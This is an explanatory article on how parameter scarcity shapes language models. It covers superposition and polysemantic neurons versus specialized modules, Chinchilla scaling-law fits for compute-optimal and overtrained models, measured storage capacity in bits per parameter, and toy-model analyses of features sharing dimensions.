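# Parameter scarcity in language model training: superposition or specialized modules

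## Features, neurons, modules and the question of scarcity

A neural network has parameter scarcity when it has too few trained weights to represent everything in its training data that would improve its predictions. Language models are the standard example. They learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text, and their training text contains far more names, facts and turns of phrase than a small set of weights can hold. The shortage is most severe in small models that developers train on many more tokens per parameter than would make the best use of the training compute, usually to get a model that is cheap to run.

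Researchers have given two accounts of how a shortage of parameters affects a network's internal structure. In one, the network packs many features into the same dimensions, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. In the other, different parts of the network specialize in different functions. Writers on both sides often use "capacity" to mean different quantities, so the term needs careful definition.

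### Width, neurons and parameters

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, the activation vector, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block takes the vector as input and adds its output to it. The running total is known as the residual stream, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as a channel that all the blocks share. After any layer, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. The number of entries in the vector, called the width, m, is the same at every layer.

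The feed-forward block multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, typically of 4m numbers. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately and multiplies by a second matrix to return to m numbers. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of the long list are the neurons. The axes of this space are special because the function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no special axes, since rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would give an equivalent model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore use the word "neuron" only for spaces whose axes are special in this way. For features in the long list, the number of available dimensions is the number of neurons rather than m.

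Counting the weights is simple. In the standard design the attention block has four matrices of size m × m, which makes 4m² weights. The feed-forward block has two matrices of size m × 4m, which makes 8m². A layer thus has about 12m² weights, and for the whole network

N ≈ 12 × layers × m².

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use this count, which ignores biases and other small terms. Doubling the width quadruples N but only doubles the number of neurons. Doubling the number of layers doubles both and leaves the width alone. One of their comparisons shows how far the quantities can drift apart. They set a very shallow, wide model against one with the shape of the largest GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019:

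| | Shallow model | GPT-2 shape |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 48 |
| Width m | 4,288 | 1,600 |
| Feed-forward neurons, all layers | 102,912 | 307,200 |
| Parameters N, by the formula | 1.32 billion | 1.47 billion |

After a correction for the small difference in N, the two losses were within 3% of each other. A model with nearly two thirds less width but three times as many neurons can therefore predict text about as well. Describing a model as "short of capacity" omits the most important detail, which is whether it lacks width, neurons or something else.

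Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding table, which assigns a vector to each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter count. This makes little difference in a large model. But for one of their small models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, the formula gives about 0.4 million parameters, while the embedding table for their 50,257 tokens has 6.4 million. *Predictable Scale* (2025) notes that OpenAI's scaling laws often excluded embeddings, while DeepMind's Chinchilla study, the source of the usual compute-optimal ratio, typically included them. A tokens-per-parameter figure for a very small model therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the parameter count includes embeddings.

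The other complication is that many recent models depart from the standard block. Some use gated feed-forward blocks or attention with fewer parameters, which changes the factor of 12. Others are mixtures of experts, which have many parallel feed-forward blocks (experts) and a router that activates only a few of them for each token. These models have more parameters in total than they use on any one token.

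The number of bits an activation vector can hold is a separate quantity. Suppose each of the vector's m entries lies between −R and R, and later layers can distinguish values that are δ apart. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) put the number of distinguishable states at no more than (1 + 2R/δ)^m. Rearranging the features inside the vector does not raise that limit.

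### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or a noun being plural. Most research on superposition assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. If each feature i has direction wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the activation vector is the sum x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, and a later layer can estimate x₁ by projecting the vector onto w₁.

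This assumption is useful but probably not universally true. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of "feature" and did not firmly commit to any. Engels and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, reported that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions and fits badly with one direction per feature. Another difficulty is practical, because researchers have to estimate both the features and their directions in a trained language model, whereas in a toy model the experimenter chooses the features and can look up their directions.

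A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a model represents more than m features in such a space by using overlapping directions from which the features can still be read. The overlap causes interference, which is the error that other active features introduce when one feature is read.

Three features can share a plane with their directions 120° apart. When only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto feature 2's direction gives −0.5, where the right answer is 0. A ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so the reading is exact as long as only one feature is active at a time. But if all three are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel, and no later computation can distinguish this case from one where no feature is active. The arrangement therefore suits sparse features, meaning ones that are rarely active. Shi and colleagues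 define superposition to exclude directions that overlap so much that no decoder can recover the features.

Superposition reduces the width needed to represent features, but a separate linear readout for each feature still takes m weights. At a width of 1,600, separate readouts for a million features would take 1.6 billion weights, more than the formula gives for the entire 48-layer model above. The rest of the network may well have too few parameters to read each of a layer's features separately.

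A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Superposition in a layer of neurons produces such neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neuron must take part in more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan et al., 2022) illustrates this with two features and two neurons. Feature 1 has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 has the direction (0.71, −0.71). The input to each neuron changes when either feature is present, so both neurons look polysemantic. Yet the features are not in superposition, because there are only two of them in two dimensions and their directions are at right angles. Projection therefore recovers each feature without interference, and a 45° rotation would give each feature its own neuron.

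Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron, and regularization or noise during training could keep them there. Superposition can also occur outside neurons, in the residual stream, where no axis is special. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence about superposition, a point Barez and colleagues make about large language models.

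### Specialized parts and removable parts

Functional specialization is the degree to which different parts of a network serve different functions. It can be spread over a network without clean borders. A dedicated module meets a stricter definition, since it is a group of neurons or weights that serves one function and that an experimenter can remove with little effect on the network's other functions.

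The experts in a mixture of experts are physically separate, but the design does not require any of them to specialize in a recognizable subject. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes the more general point that separate parts need not acquire meaningful roles. It also reports that forcing the weights to cluster inside module boundaries reduced accuracy and still did not give the modules roles related to the task.

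A specialized neuron does not have to belong to a module. In experiments that Shi and colleagues summarize, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found individual neurons that detect French text in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Switching off one such neuron raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model's neuron is specialized in the sense that it responds to French, but removing it hardly changes the predictions, so the model's handling of French presumably depends on much else. One neuron in each of two models is weak evidence for a claim about size. Showing that a model has a French module would require finding a group of neurons whose removal destroys its French and spares its English.

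Modules and superposition can also exist together. Scherlis and colleagues show that whenever a set of features makes full use of the available dimensions, the feature directions fall into one or more blocks. Features in the same block interfere with each other, and features in different blocks do not. Their own toy model always has one large block, whereas the one that Elhage and colleagues trained forms several small ones. Now imagine a network that keeps two neurons for French and two others for program code, and packs five features into each pair. Two French features that are active together will blur each other, but no French feature will disturb the reading of a code feature. An experimenter could cut out the French pair whole, and it would be a perfectly good module, full of superposed features. (The blocks of Scherlis and colleagues are sets of directions, so they amount to groups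 of neurons only if they happen to line up with the neuron axes.)

The rotated pair of features is the opposite case, in which each feature has a full dimension to itself but neither neuron is a module. Deleting the first neuron while only feature 1 is active changes the activation to (0, 0.71). Projection then gives 0.5 for feature 1, half the correct value, and −0.5 for feature 2, which is absent. Having its own dimension therefore does not guarantee that a feature can be removed by deleting neurons.

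### Drop, share or reserve

Suppose a network has no free dimensions, but representing one more feature would lower the loss. Training can then leave the feature out, represent it in dimensions it shares with other features, or give it a dimension of its own, taken from something else.

Elhage and colleagues work with the same outcomes. Their smallest example has two features and one dimension, with a single weight for each feature. The weights [1, 0] represent only the first feature, while [0, 1] dedicate the dimension to the second and drop the first. With [1, −1], the features share the dimension. One raises the activation and the other lowers it, and the network fails to recover them only when both are active at once.

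With only one dimension, dedicating it to a single feature and sharing it between features look like rival choices, but with more dimensions both can occur side by side. Elhage and colleagues consider several arrangements of three features in two dimensions. In one of them, the third feature has its own dimension and the other two share the remaining one, at opposite ends. Scherlis and colleagues likewise find, in their toy model, that the best allocation can give important features a full dimension, make less important ones share, and leave out the least important.

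The specialized modules account describes reservation on a larger scale, where a function has a group of neurons or weights to itself. It connects specialization with resource constraints, both of which appear in the title of a 2021 paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*.

Whether a shortage of parameters leads to sharing or to separation may depend on how a designer shrinks the model and on whether the question concerns features or modules. Narrowing the layers and removing some of them both reduce N, but only narrowing removes dimensions from the residual stream. An answer for features may not hold for modules, because a network could divide its functions cleanly between groups of neurons and still represent features in superposition within every group.

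Whether a model stores its abilities in specialized modules or in superposition matters to anyone who wants to find or remove one of them. An ability with its own module could be removed by deleting that module's neurons, but one whose features share dimensions with unrelated features is hard to find by examining individual neurons and hard to delete without harming the rest of the model. Knowing how an ability is stored would still not solve the practical problem, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, identifying a mechanism does not by itself give reliable control over the behaviour.

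## How scarce parameters are in compute-optimal and overtrained models

The loss of a language model measures how badly it predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Developers can lower the loss by adding parameters or by training on more text. Comparing how much each would lower the loss shows which one a given model needs more.

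### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since even a perfect model could not predict every next word. The parameter term, A/N^α, is the extra loss from having only N parameters. The data term, B/D^β, is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Their sum is the reducible loss.

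Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter accounts for roughly two operations in making the prediction and four in working out how to change the weights.

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute. Making the model 1% larger then means training it on about 1% less text. The larger size lowers the parameter term by about α% of its value, and the missing text raises the data term by about β% of its value. A larger model is worth having as long as the reduction is bigger than the increase, so the best choice lies where they cancel:

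αA/N^α = βB/D^β

(Substituting D = C/6N into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the same condition.)

The fitted exponents α and β are close to each other, so the two terms are also close at the optimum. The parameter term is β/(α + β) of the reducible loss, or 51% with the best available constants. A compute-optimal model therefore has no special shortage of parameters. More parameters would improve it, but spending the same compute on more text would improve it just as much.

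This changed how developers divided their compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into size: with ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, which means a factor of about 3.2 each. Large models of the time were far from this. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each learned from only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues spent Gopher's compute on a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which they called Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. (Chinchilla also used a different optimizer and a slightly different tokenizer, so its size and its quantity of text were not the only changes.)

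Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than they would have been if the schedule had ended at that point, so short training runs looked less effective than they are. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies that attribute the gap to other causes. One points to how each group counted parameters, and the other to the warm-up period, the tuning of the optimizer and how compute in the last layer was counted.

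### Checking the constants

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the optimum in three ways, and fitting the formula gave the odd result. Their fitted constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods agreed with the ratio of 20 that they used for Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication from the research organization Epoch AI, found out why. They had no access to the original losses, so they recovered 240 data points from a published figure by reading the position and colour of each dot. The original fitting program, it turned out, had stopped before it reached the best constants. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 100 billion tokens. Their own fit was

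L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it puts the optimum at about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

The replication also has weaknesses. Losses read from the figure's colour scale are accurate only to within about 0.01, and a blog post, Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), reports errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues extracted the data. Their standard error for B is 1,293, more than half the estimate, although an error in B can partly offset one in β. For training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, they consider any ratio between 4 and 40 consistent with the fit. The general advice has held up better than the individual constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original analysis in several ways and confirmed its main findings.

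### An 8-billion-parameter model at two training lengths

A ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process a token, however long it was trained, so a company that expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as deliberately overtrained.

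Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, is a well-known example. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give its size as 8 billion parameters and its training text as 15 trillion tokens. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, about 94 times the compute-optimal ratio. Putting these numbers into the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues shows how the balance of shortages differs from that in earlier models:

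| | Tokens per parameter | Parameter term | Data term | Parameter term's share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 28% |
| Chinchilla (70 billion, 1.4 trillion) | 20 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 52% |
| 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 20 | 0.173 | 0.166 | 51% |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 0.173 | 0.032 | 85% |

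If the 8-billion-parameter model is trained on 160 billion tokens, doubling either its parameters or its training text would lower its loss by 0.037. With 15 trillion tokens, doubling the parameters would still lower the loss by 0.037, but doubling the text would lower it by only 0.007.

The parameter term is 0.173 at both training lengths. According to this formula, longer training doesn't change the shortage of parameters but removes most of the shortage of data. The overtrained model has a lower predicted loss, 2.02 against 2.16. Most of its remaining reducible loss comes from its size, and more text can't remove that part. Even with unlimited text, the formula gives an 8-billion-parameter model a loss of 1.99. The compute used to train it on 15 trillion tokens could instead train a compute-optimal model with about 81 billion parameters to a predicted loss of 1.97.

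Developers accept this because a smaller model takes less compute to run. A compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss as the overtrained one, 2.02, would have about 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens. Training it would take about 1.3 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of the 7.2 × 10²³ that the 8-billion-parameter model needs. But the smaller model uses about 51 billion fewer operations on every token it processes, so after about 11 trillion tokens of use, it has saved as many operations as the extra training took. It also needs less memory, so it can run on cheaper hardware.

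The case for overtraining is stronger still when users sample many answers to the same question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, considered a user with a fixed budget for running the model, who can make more attempts with a smaller one. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was correct. Using formulas fitted to 106 models, they found that the best choice was much smaller and much more overtrained than a model sized by the Chinchilla rule. They then trained new models in the range predicted to be best, and these beat the compute-optimal ones under various fixed running budgets. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and counting any correct attempt as a success suits tasks where someone can check the answers.

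### How far to trust the 85%

The 85% figure is a long extrapolation, because 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the roughly 500 billion used in the longest training runs behind the formula. The figure also depends on the choice of constants. With the original, unrounded constants of Hoffmann and colleagues, the parameter term's share rises from about 40% to about 71%. Parameters are the main shortage in the overtrained model with either set of constants, but the two sets give different estimates of how much more text would help.

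A deeper problem is that the formula adds the two terms, which assumes that the value of an extra parameter does not depend on the amount of text. Videau and colleagues tested this on two collections of training runs, one with 404 combinations of size and text and the other with 134. The additive formula worked well in the middle of each collection and worst at the edges, where a model had far too much or far too little text for its size. For runs longer than those used to fit the formula, its loss predictions were off by an average of 2.0% in one collection and 1.4% in the other. On a loss of 2.02, these errors amount to 0.03 to 0.04, which is as large as the entire data term of the overtrained model.

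They propose adding one more constant, k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

Setting k to 1 gives the Chinchilla formula. With k below 1, an extra parameter becomes more valuable as the amount of training text grows, so overtraining would worsen the parameter shortage both in absolute terms and as a share of the loss. Videau and colleagues found k between 0.31 and 0.45 in their two main collections. On the original Chinchilla measurements and a collection of models trained on code, k was between 0.77 and 0.90, and the new formula predicted losses about as well as the Chinchilla formula. The extra shortage may therefore be substantial for some training data and slight for others.

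Their results also suggest that the best ratio is not always 20 tokens per parameter. In one collection it fell as compute grew, and in the other the fitted constants implied that it would rise. "Compute-optimal" is best understood as a range around 20, and a model with 1,875 tokens per parameter is well outside that range on any of these estimates.

### Storage capacity in bits

The loss shows how much a shortage of parameters worsens a model's predictions, but not how much information the parameters can hold. Two studies have measured this capacity directly by training models on artificial data whose information content the experimenters knew exactly.

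In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated short biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people. Each biography gave a birth date (67,200 possibilities), birth city (200), university (300), field of study (100), employer (263) and city of work. The employer determined the city of work, and the other values were random, so specifying one person's attributes takes about 47 bits. Since a model can't infer a person's university from their birthday, it can answer correctly only if it has stored the facts. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of the biographies, trained models of many sizes from scratch, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

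Allen-Zhu and Li found that language models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when the training text presented each fact about 1,000 times. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could hold the biographies of roughly four million people. The rate barely changed when they altered the model's depth, its width or the kind of facts. With only 100 exposures to each fact, it fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

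Useful facts make up only part of real training text. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as many tokens of what they call junk. The models then stored 20 times less useful knowledge for facts with 100 exposures, 3 times less at 300 exposures, and 1.3 times less at 1,000. When a special token marked the useful passages, much as a web address might mark an encyclopedia page, the reduction at 100 exposures was only a factor of 2. Counting the useful facts a model has learned can therefore greatly underestimate its capacity.

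Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of random tokens, in which no token helps predict the next, so a model can beat chance only by memorizing. They measured how many bits the trained model would save in compressing the training data. As they enlarged the dataset, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the size of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These averages come from models with fewer than 7 million parameters, and individual results ranged from 2.9 to 4.2.

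The two estimates probably differ mostly because they come from different tasks. A model trained on random sequences only has to continue a string it has already seen. The wording of the biographies varies, so a model trained on them must learn the sentences as well as the facts and connect the two. Neither number necessarily applies exactly to a large model trained on ordinary text, where the same weights also have to handle grammar and reasoning. Still, the rough range of 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter is good enough for comparing a model's storage with the size of its training set.

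### Storage compared with training text

Dividing the capacity by the number of tokens per parameter gives the storage available for each training token. For comparison, the constant E in the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues estimates the loss that even an ideal model would have on ordinary text, which is 1.82 nats, or about 2.6 bits, per token. Storing the text exactly would take at least that many bits per token.

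| | 20 tokens per parameter | 1,875 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Storage per token, at 2 bits per parameter | 0.10 bits | 0.0011 bits |
| Storage per token, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.18 bits | 0.0019 bits |
| Unpredictable content per token | about 2.6 bits | about 2.6 bits |

To memorize its training set, the compute-optimal model would need 15 to 26 times as many bits as it can store, and the overtrained model would need about 1,400 to 2,500 times as many. Repeated passages would lower these factors, since a model has to store a passage only once. Both models are short of bits in this sense, even though the compute-optimal one is no shorter of parameters than of data.

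Morris and colleagues also studied what happens when the training data exceed a model's capacity. To separate memorization of particular training examples from general learning about language, they compared a model trained on ordinary text with a larger one that had seen much more text, and counted as memorized only what the larger model could not predict. As the training set grew, the smaller model memorized more until its capacity was full. Beyond that point, it memorized less about particular examples and began to learn patterns that also helped on new text. Around the same point they saw double descent, in which the loss on unseen text improves, gets worse for a while and then improves again. They expect most modern language models to be so far beyond this point that nobody could reliably tell from a model's predictions whether an average passage was in its training set.

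An overtrained model has far less storage per token than a compute-optimal model of the same size, but the same total storage, because capacity depends on the number of weights. Longer training changes how much of that capacity the model uses. A fact that comes up 10 times in 160 billion tokens would come up about 940 times in 15 trillion tokens of similar text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, going from 100 exposures to 1,000 doubled the stored information and undid most of the damage from junk data. They doubt that training beyond 1,000 exposures would add much.

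Evidence from released models is consistent with size limiting how much factual knowledge a model can hold. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions ranging from common knowledge to the research fields of little-known computer scientists. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91% of the variation. Models of a given size did not get significantly better at these questions over time, although their scores on reasoning tests improved quickly.

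Li takes this as a sign that developers cannot compress facts the way they can compress skills. The result is harder to reconcile with the idea that longer training keeps filling a model's storage. Morris and colleagues note that training sets have grown while parameter counts have stayed in the billions, so newer models should on average have fuller storage and answer more questions. Perhaps the older models were already nearly full, or the additional text repeated common facts and left the obscure ones rare. Release date is also a poor proxy for training length, and the study is a preprint by one author at a company. A better test would compare several checkpoints of the same model during training.

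### Do overtrained models use their parameters more fully?

Nobody can yet directly measure how much of a trained language model's capacity is in use, so researchers have looked at indirect signs, such as sensitivity to rounding. Developers often round a finished model's weights to 8 or 4 bits each to save memory. If long training packs more information into every weight, rounding should do more damage to an overtrained model. Kumar and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both reported this greater damage in 2024.

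However, greater damage from rounding does not prove that the weights were full. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded models that held about 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 8 bits did not reduce their storage, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of information, so lack of space does not explain the loss. Training at higher precision had probably stored some of the information in small differences between weights, which rounding erased. Longer training could make a model depend more on such differences whether or not it was nearly full. The damage also depends on the rounding method, so it is at best a rough measure of how full a model is.

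The other sign comes from training a finished model further. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments in two stages. They trained a base model on D₁ tokens of web text and then continued for another D₂ tokens. In some experiments the new text consisted of code or mathematics. In others they kept the same kind of text but enlarged the model, either by copying its layers or by widening them. The final loss followed

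L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where the constants are specific to this formula. A longer first stage gives the second a better start, but it also makes the exponent of D₂ smaller in size, so each additional token of new text helps less. Every tenfold increase in D₁ weakens the exponent by the same amount.

This is what one would expect if the base model had run out of free parameters and had to overwrite old knowledge to make room for new, but then enlarging the model should have helped. Instead, Liew and Kato found that the exponent weakened more in the enlarged models, which had twice as many parameters, than in those that moved on to code. Removing the α₃ term from their formula raised its typical error only from 0.0016 to 0.0021 on the code experiments, but from 0.0028 to 0.0078 on the models whose layers they had copied.

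Liew and Kato relate the effect to loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to learn new tasks more slowly after long training on old ones. On their explanation, long training leaves the weights in a state that slows further learning, which could happen even in a network with plenty of spare capacity. Roberts and colleagues also found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, which fits either loss of plasticity or a shortage of parameters. A shortage could still explain the results with enlarged models, because copied layers start as duplicates and may take a long time to become useful. Even so, those results are evidence against treating slower learning as a direct measure of how much of a network's capacity is in use.

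The loss formula is the best evidence here that small overtrained models are short of parameters, and the bit counts roughly indicate how much those parameters can hold. Neither depends on how a network arranges its features. Allen-Zhu and Li got close to 2 bits per parameter even from models without feed-forward layers, which lack the neurons that could form dedicated modules or be polysemantic. N in the loss formula is a single number that does not distinguish width from depth. Liu and Gore (2026) separate the two in *Neural Scaling Universality*. For a model of the best shape, they attribute two thirds of the parameter term to limited width, which they explain by interference between features in superposition.

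## How a shortage of width leads to shared dimensions in toy models

The interference that Liu and Gore describe is easiest to study in toy models, small networks trained on artificial data. The scarce resource in these models is the width, m. The experimenter supplies more than m features and observes which ones the network keeps.

### Compressing features into a narrow layer

Elhage and colleagues imagined a large network with a separate neuron for every feature and asked how well a narrow layer could hold the same information. Each input to their toy model is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is usually inactive, with xᵢ = 0. It is active with probability p, independently of the others, and xᵢ is then drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

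The model multiplies the input by a matrix W to get a vector h of only m numbers. Column i of W is the feature's direction, wᵢ. To recover feature i, the model projects h onto wᵢ, adds a trained constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies a ReLU:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of the loss

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. A language model has no explicit list of importances, but some features help it predict the next token far more than others, and the weights Iᵢ stand in for that difference.

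The bias lets the model output a feature's average value when the feature has no direction in h, which is a better guess than zero. For a feature that does have a direction, a slightly negative bias can push small amounts of interference below zero, and the ReLU then sets them to exactly zero.

Without the ReLU, the model is linear and does best by representing only the m most important features, because an extra feature always adds more interference than benefit. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues ran one experiment with 20 features and 5 dimensions, in which each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the model represented only the five most important. As the features were made rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, and eventually the most important ones did too. Features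 that shared dimensions first formed pairs with opposite directions and later formed more complicated arrangements.

Rarity matters so much because, as with the three features in a plane, the ReLU can remove all the interference when only one feature is active. With 20 features and p = 0.01, about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 17% have exactly one, and fewer than 2% have two or more. A feature in an opposite pair therefore rarely causes an error, while a dropped feature causes one every time it is active.

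### Two features in one dimension

To map the possible outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p for both features from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten models, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest.

"Toy Models of Superposition" plots the results as a phase diagram, like the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. The diagram has one region where the model keeps only the first feature, another where it keeps only the second, and a third between them where it stores both in opposite directions. This third region appears only when the features are sparse. The borders are sharp because the best arrangement switches abruptly from one set of weights to a quite different one.

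A short calculation for two equally important features shows where such a border comes from. Suppose the model dedicates the dimension to feature 1, which it then reads perfectly. The best it can do for feature 2 is to output the mean, p/2. The average of x₂² is p/3, so the expected squared error is the variance:

cost of keeping one feature = p/3 − p²/4

Now suppose the features have weights 1 and −1, with no bias. The layer holds x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, the stronger one comes out too small by the strength of the weaker one, and the weaker one comes out as zero. Each output is therefore wrong by the weaker feature's strength. The square of the weaker of two random strengths averages 1/6, so the two errors together cost 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², which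 gives

cost of sharing = p²/3

Sharing is cheaper when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, keeping one feature costs about 0.031 and sharing costs about 0.003. At p = 0.01 the gap is about a hundredfold. (Both costs are special cases of formulas in *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026). The p² assumes that the features occur independently, and sharing costs more if they tend to occur together.)

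The same calculation works when the second feature has a different importance, V. Dropping it costs V(p/3 − p²/4), dropping the first costs p/3 − p²/4, and sharing costs (1 + V)p²/6. Comparing the three gives a simple version of the phase diagram:

| Probability of being active, p | Drop the second feature if V is | Share if V is | Drop the first feature if V is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
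| 0.3 | below 0.24 | 0.24 to 4.2 | above 4.2 |
| 0.1 | below 0.06 | 0.06 to 17.5 | above 17.5 |

However, the 4/7 threshold compares only two arrangements, and training can also change the biases and the lengths of the weights. With weights of 0.71 and −0.71 and a bias of p/2, the expected error before the ReLU is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for keeping one feature. The ReLU then lowers the error by removing some negative outputs, since no true value is negative. So for two equally important features, some form of sharing is better than dedicating the dimension to one of them at any p below 1.

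Near p = 1 the gain is tiny, and the result can barely be called superposition. The ReLU hardly matters there, and a linear readout cannot separate the features well. Shi and colleagues note that when two features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With weights of 1 and −1 and a ReLU, only about 5% is unexplained at p = 0.1, and this share shrinks towards zero as the features get rarer.

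### How much of a dimension each feature gets

When there are several dimensions, a feature can share them in more ways than as half of an opposite pair. Elhage and colleagues and Scherlis and colleagues use the same measure of a feature's share, its feature capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0 by convention. If the features have equal length, two pointing in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, and three at 120° to each other have 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 each.

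The capacities in a pair add up to 1 and those in the triangle add up to 2, matching the number of dimensions each arrangement occupies. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed m, the layer's width. Once the total reaches m, a feature can gain capacity only if another loses some.

Elhage and colleagues studied how training divides 30 dimensions among 400 equally important features. The features' capacities clustered at a few values, such as 2/3 of a dimension for features arranged in triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. The average stayed at half a dimension per feature over a wide range of sparsity. Doubling the width doubled the number of features the model learned. The researchers warned that some of this regular geometry may be specific to the toy model.

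How often a feature occurs also affects its share. In another experiment, five features with p = 0.05 formed a regular pentagon in a plane. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away and left it more room. When they made it much rarer, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the model stopped representing the rare feature.

Scherlis and colleagues explain these outcomes with marginal reasoning like that used in economics. At the best allocation, moving a little capacity from one feature to another cannot lower the loss. A little more capacity must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount per unit, λ, for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a dedicated dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss by more than λ per unit when the feature already has nearly a whole dimension. The model drops a feature if even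 the first small amount of capacity would reduce the loss by less than λ per unit.

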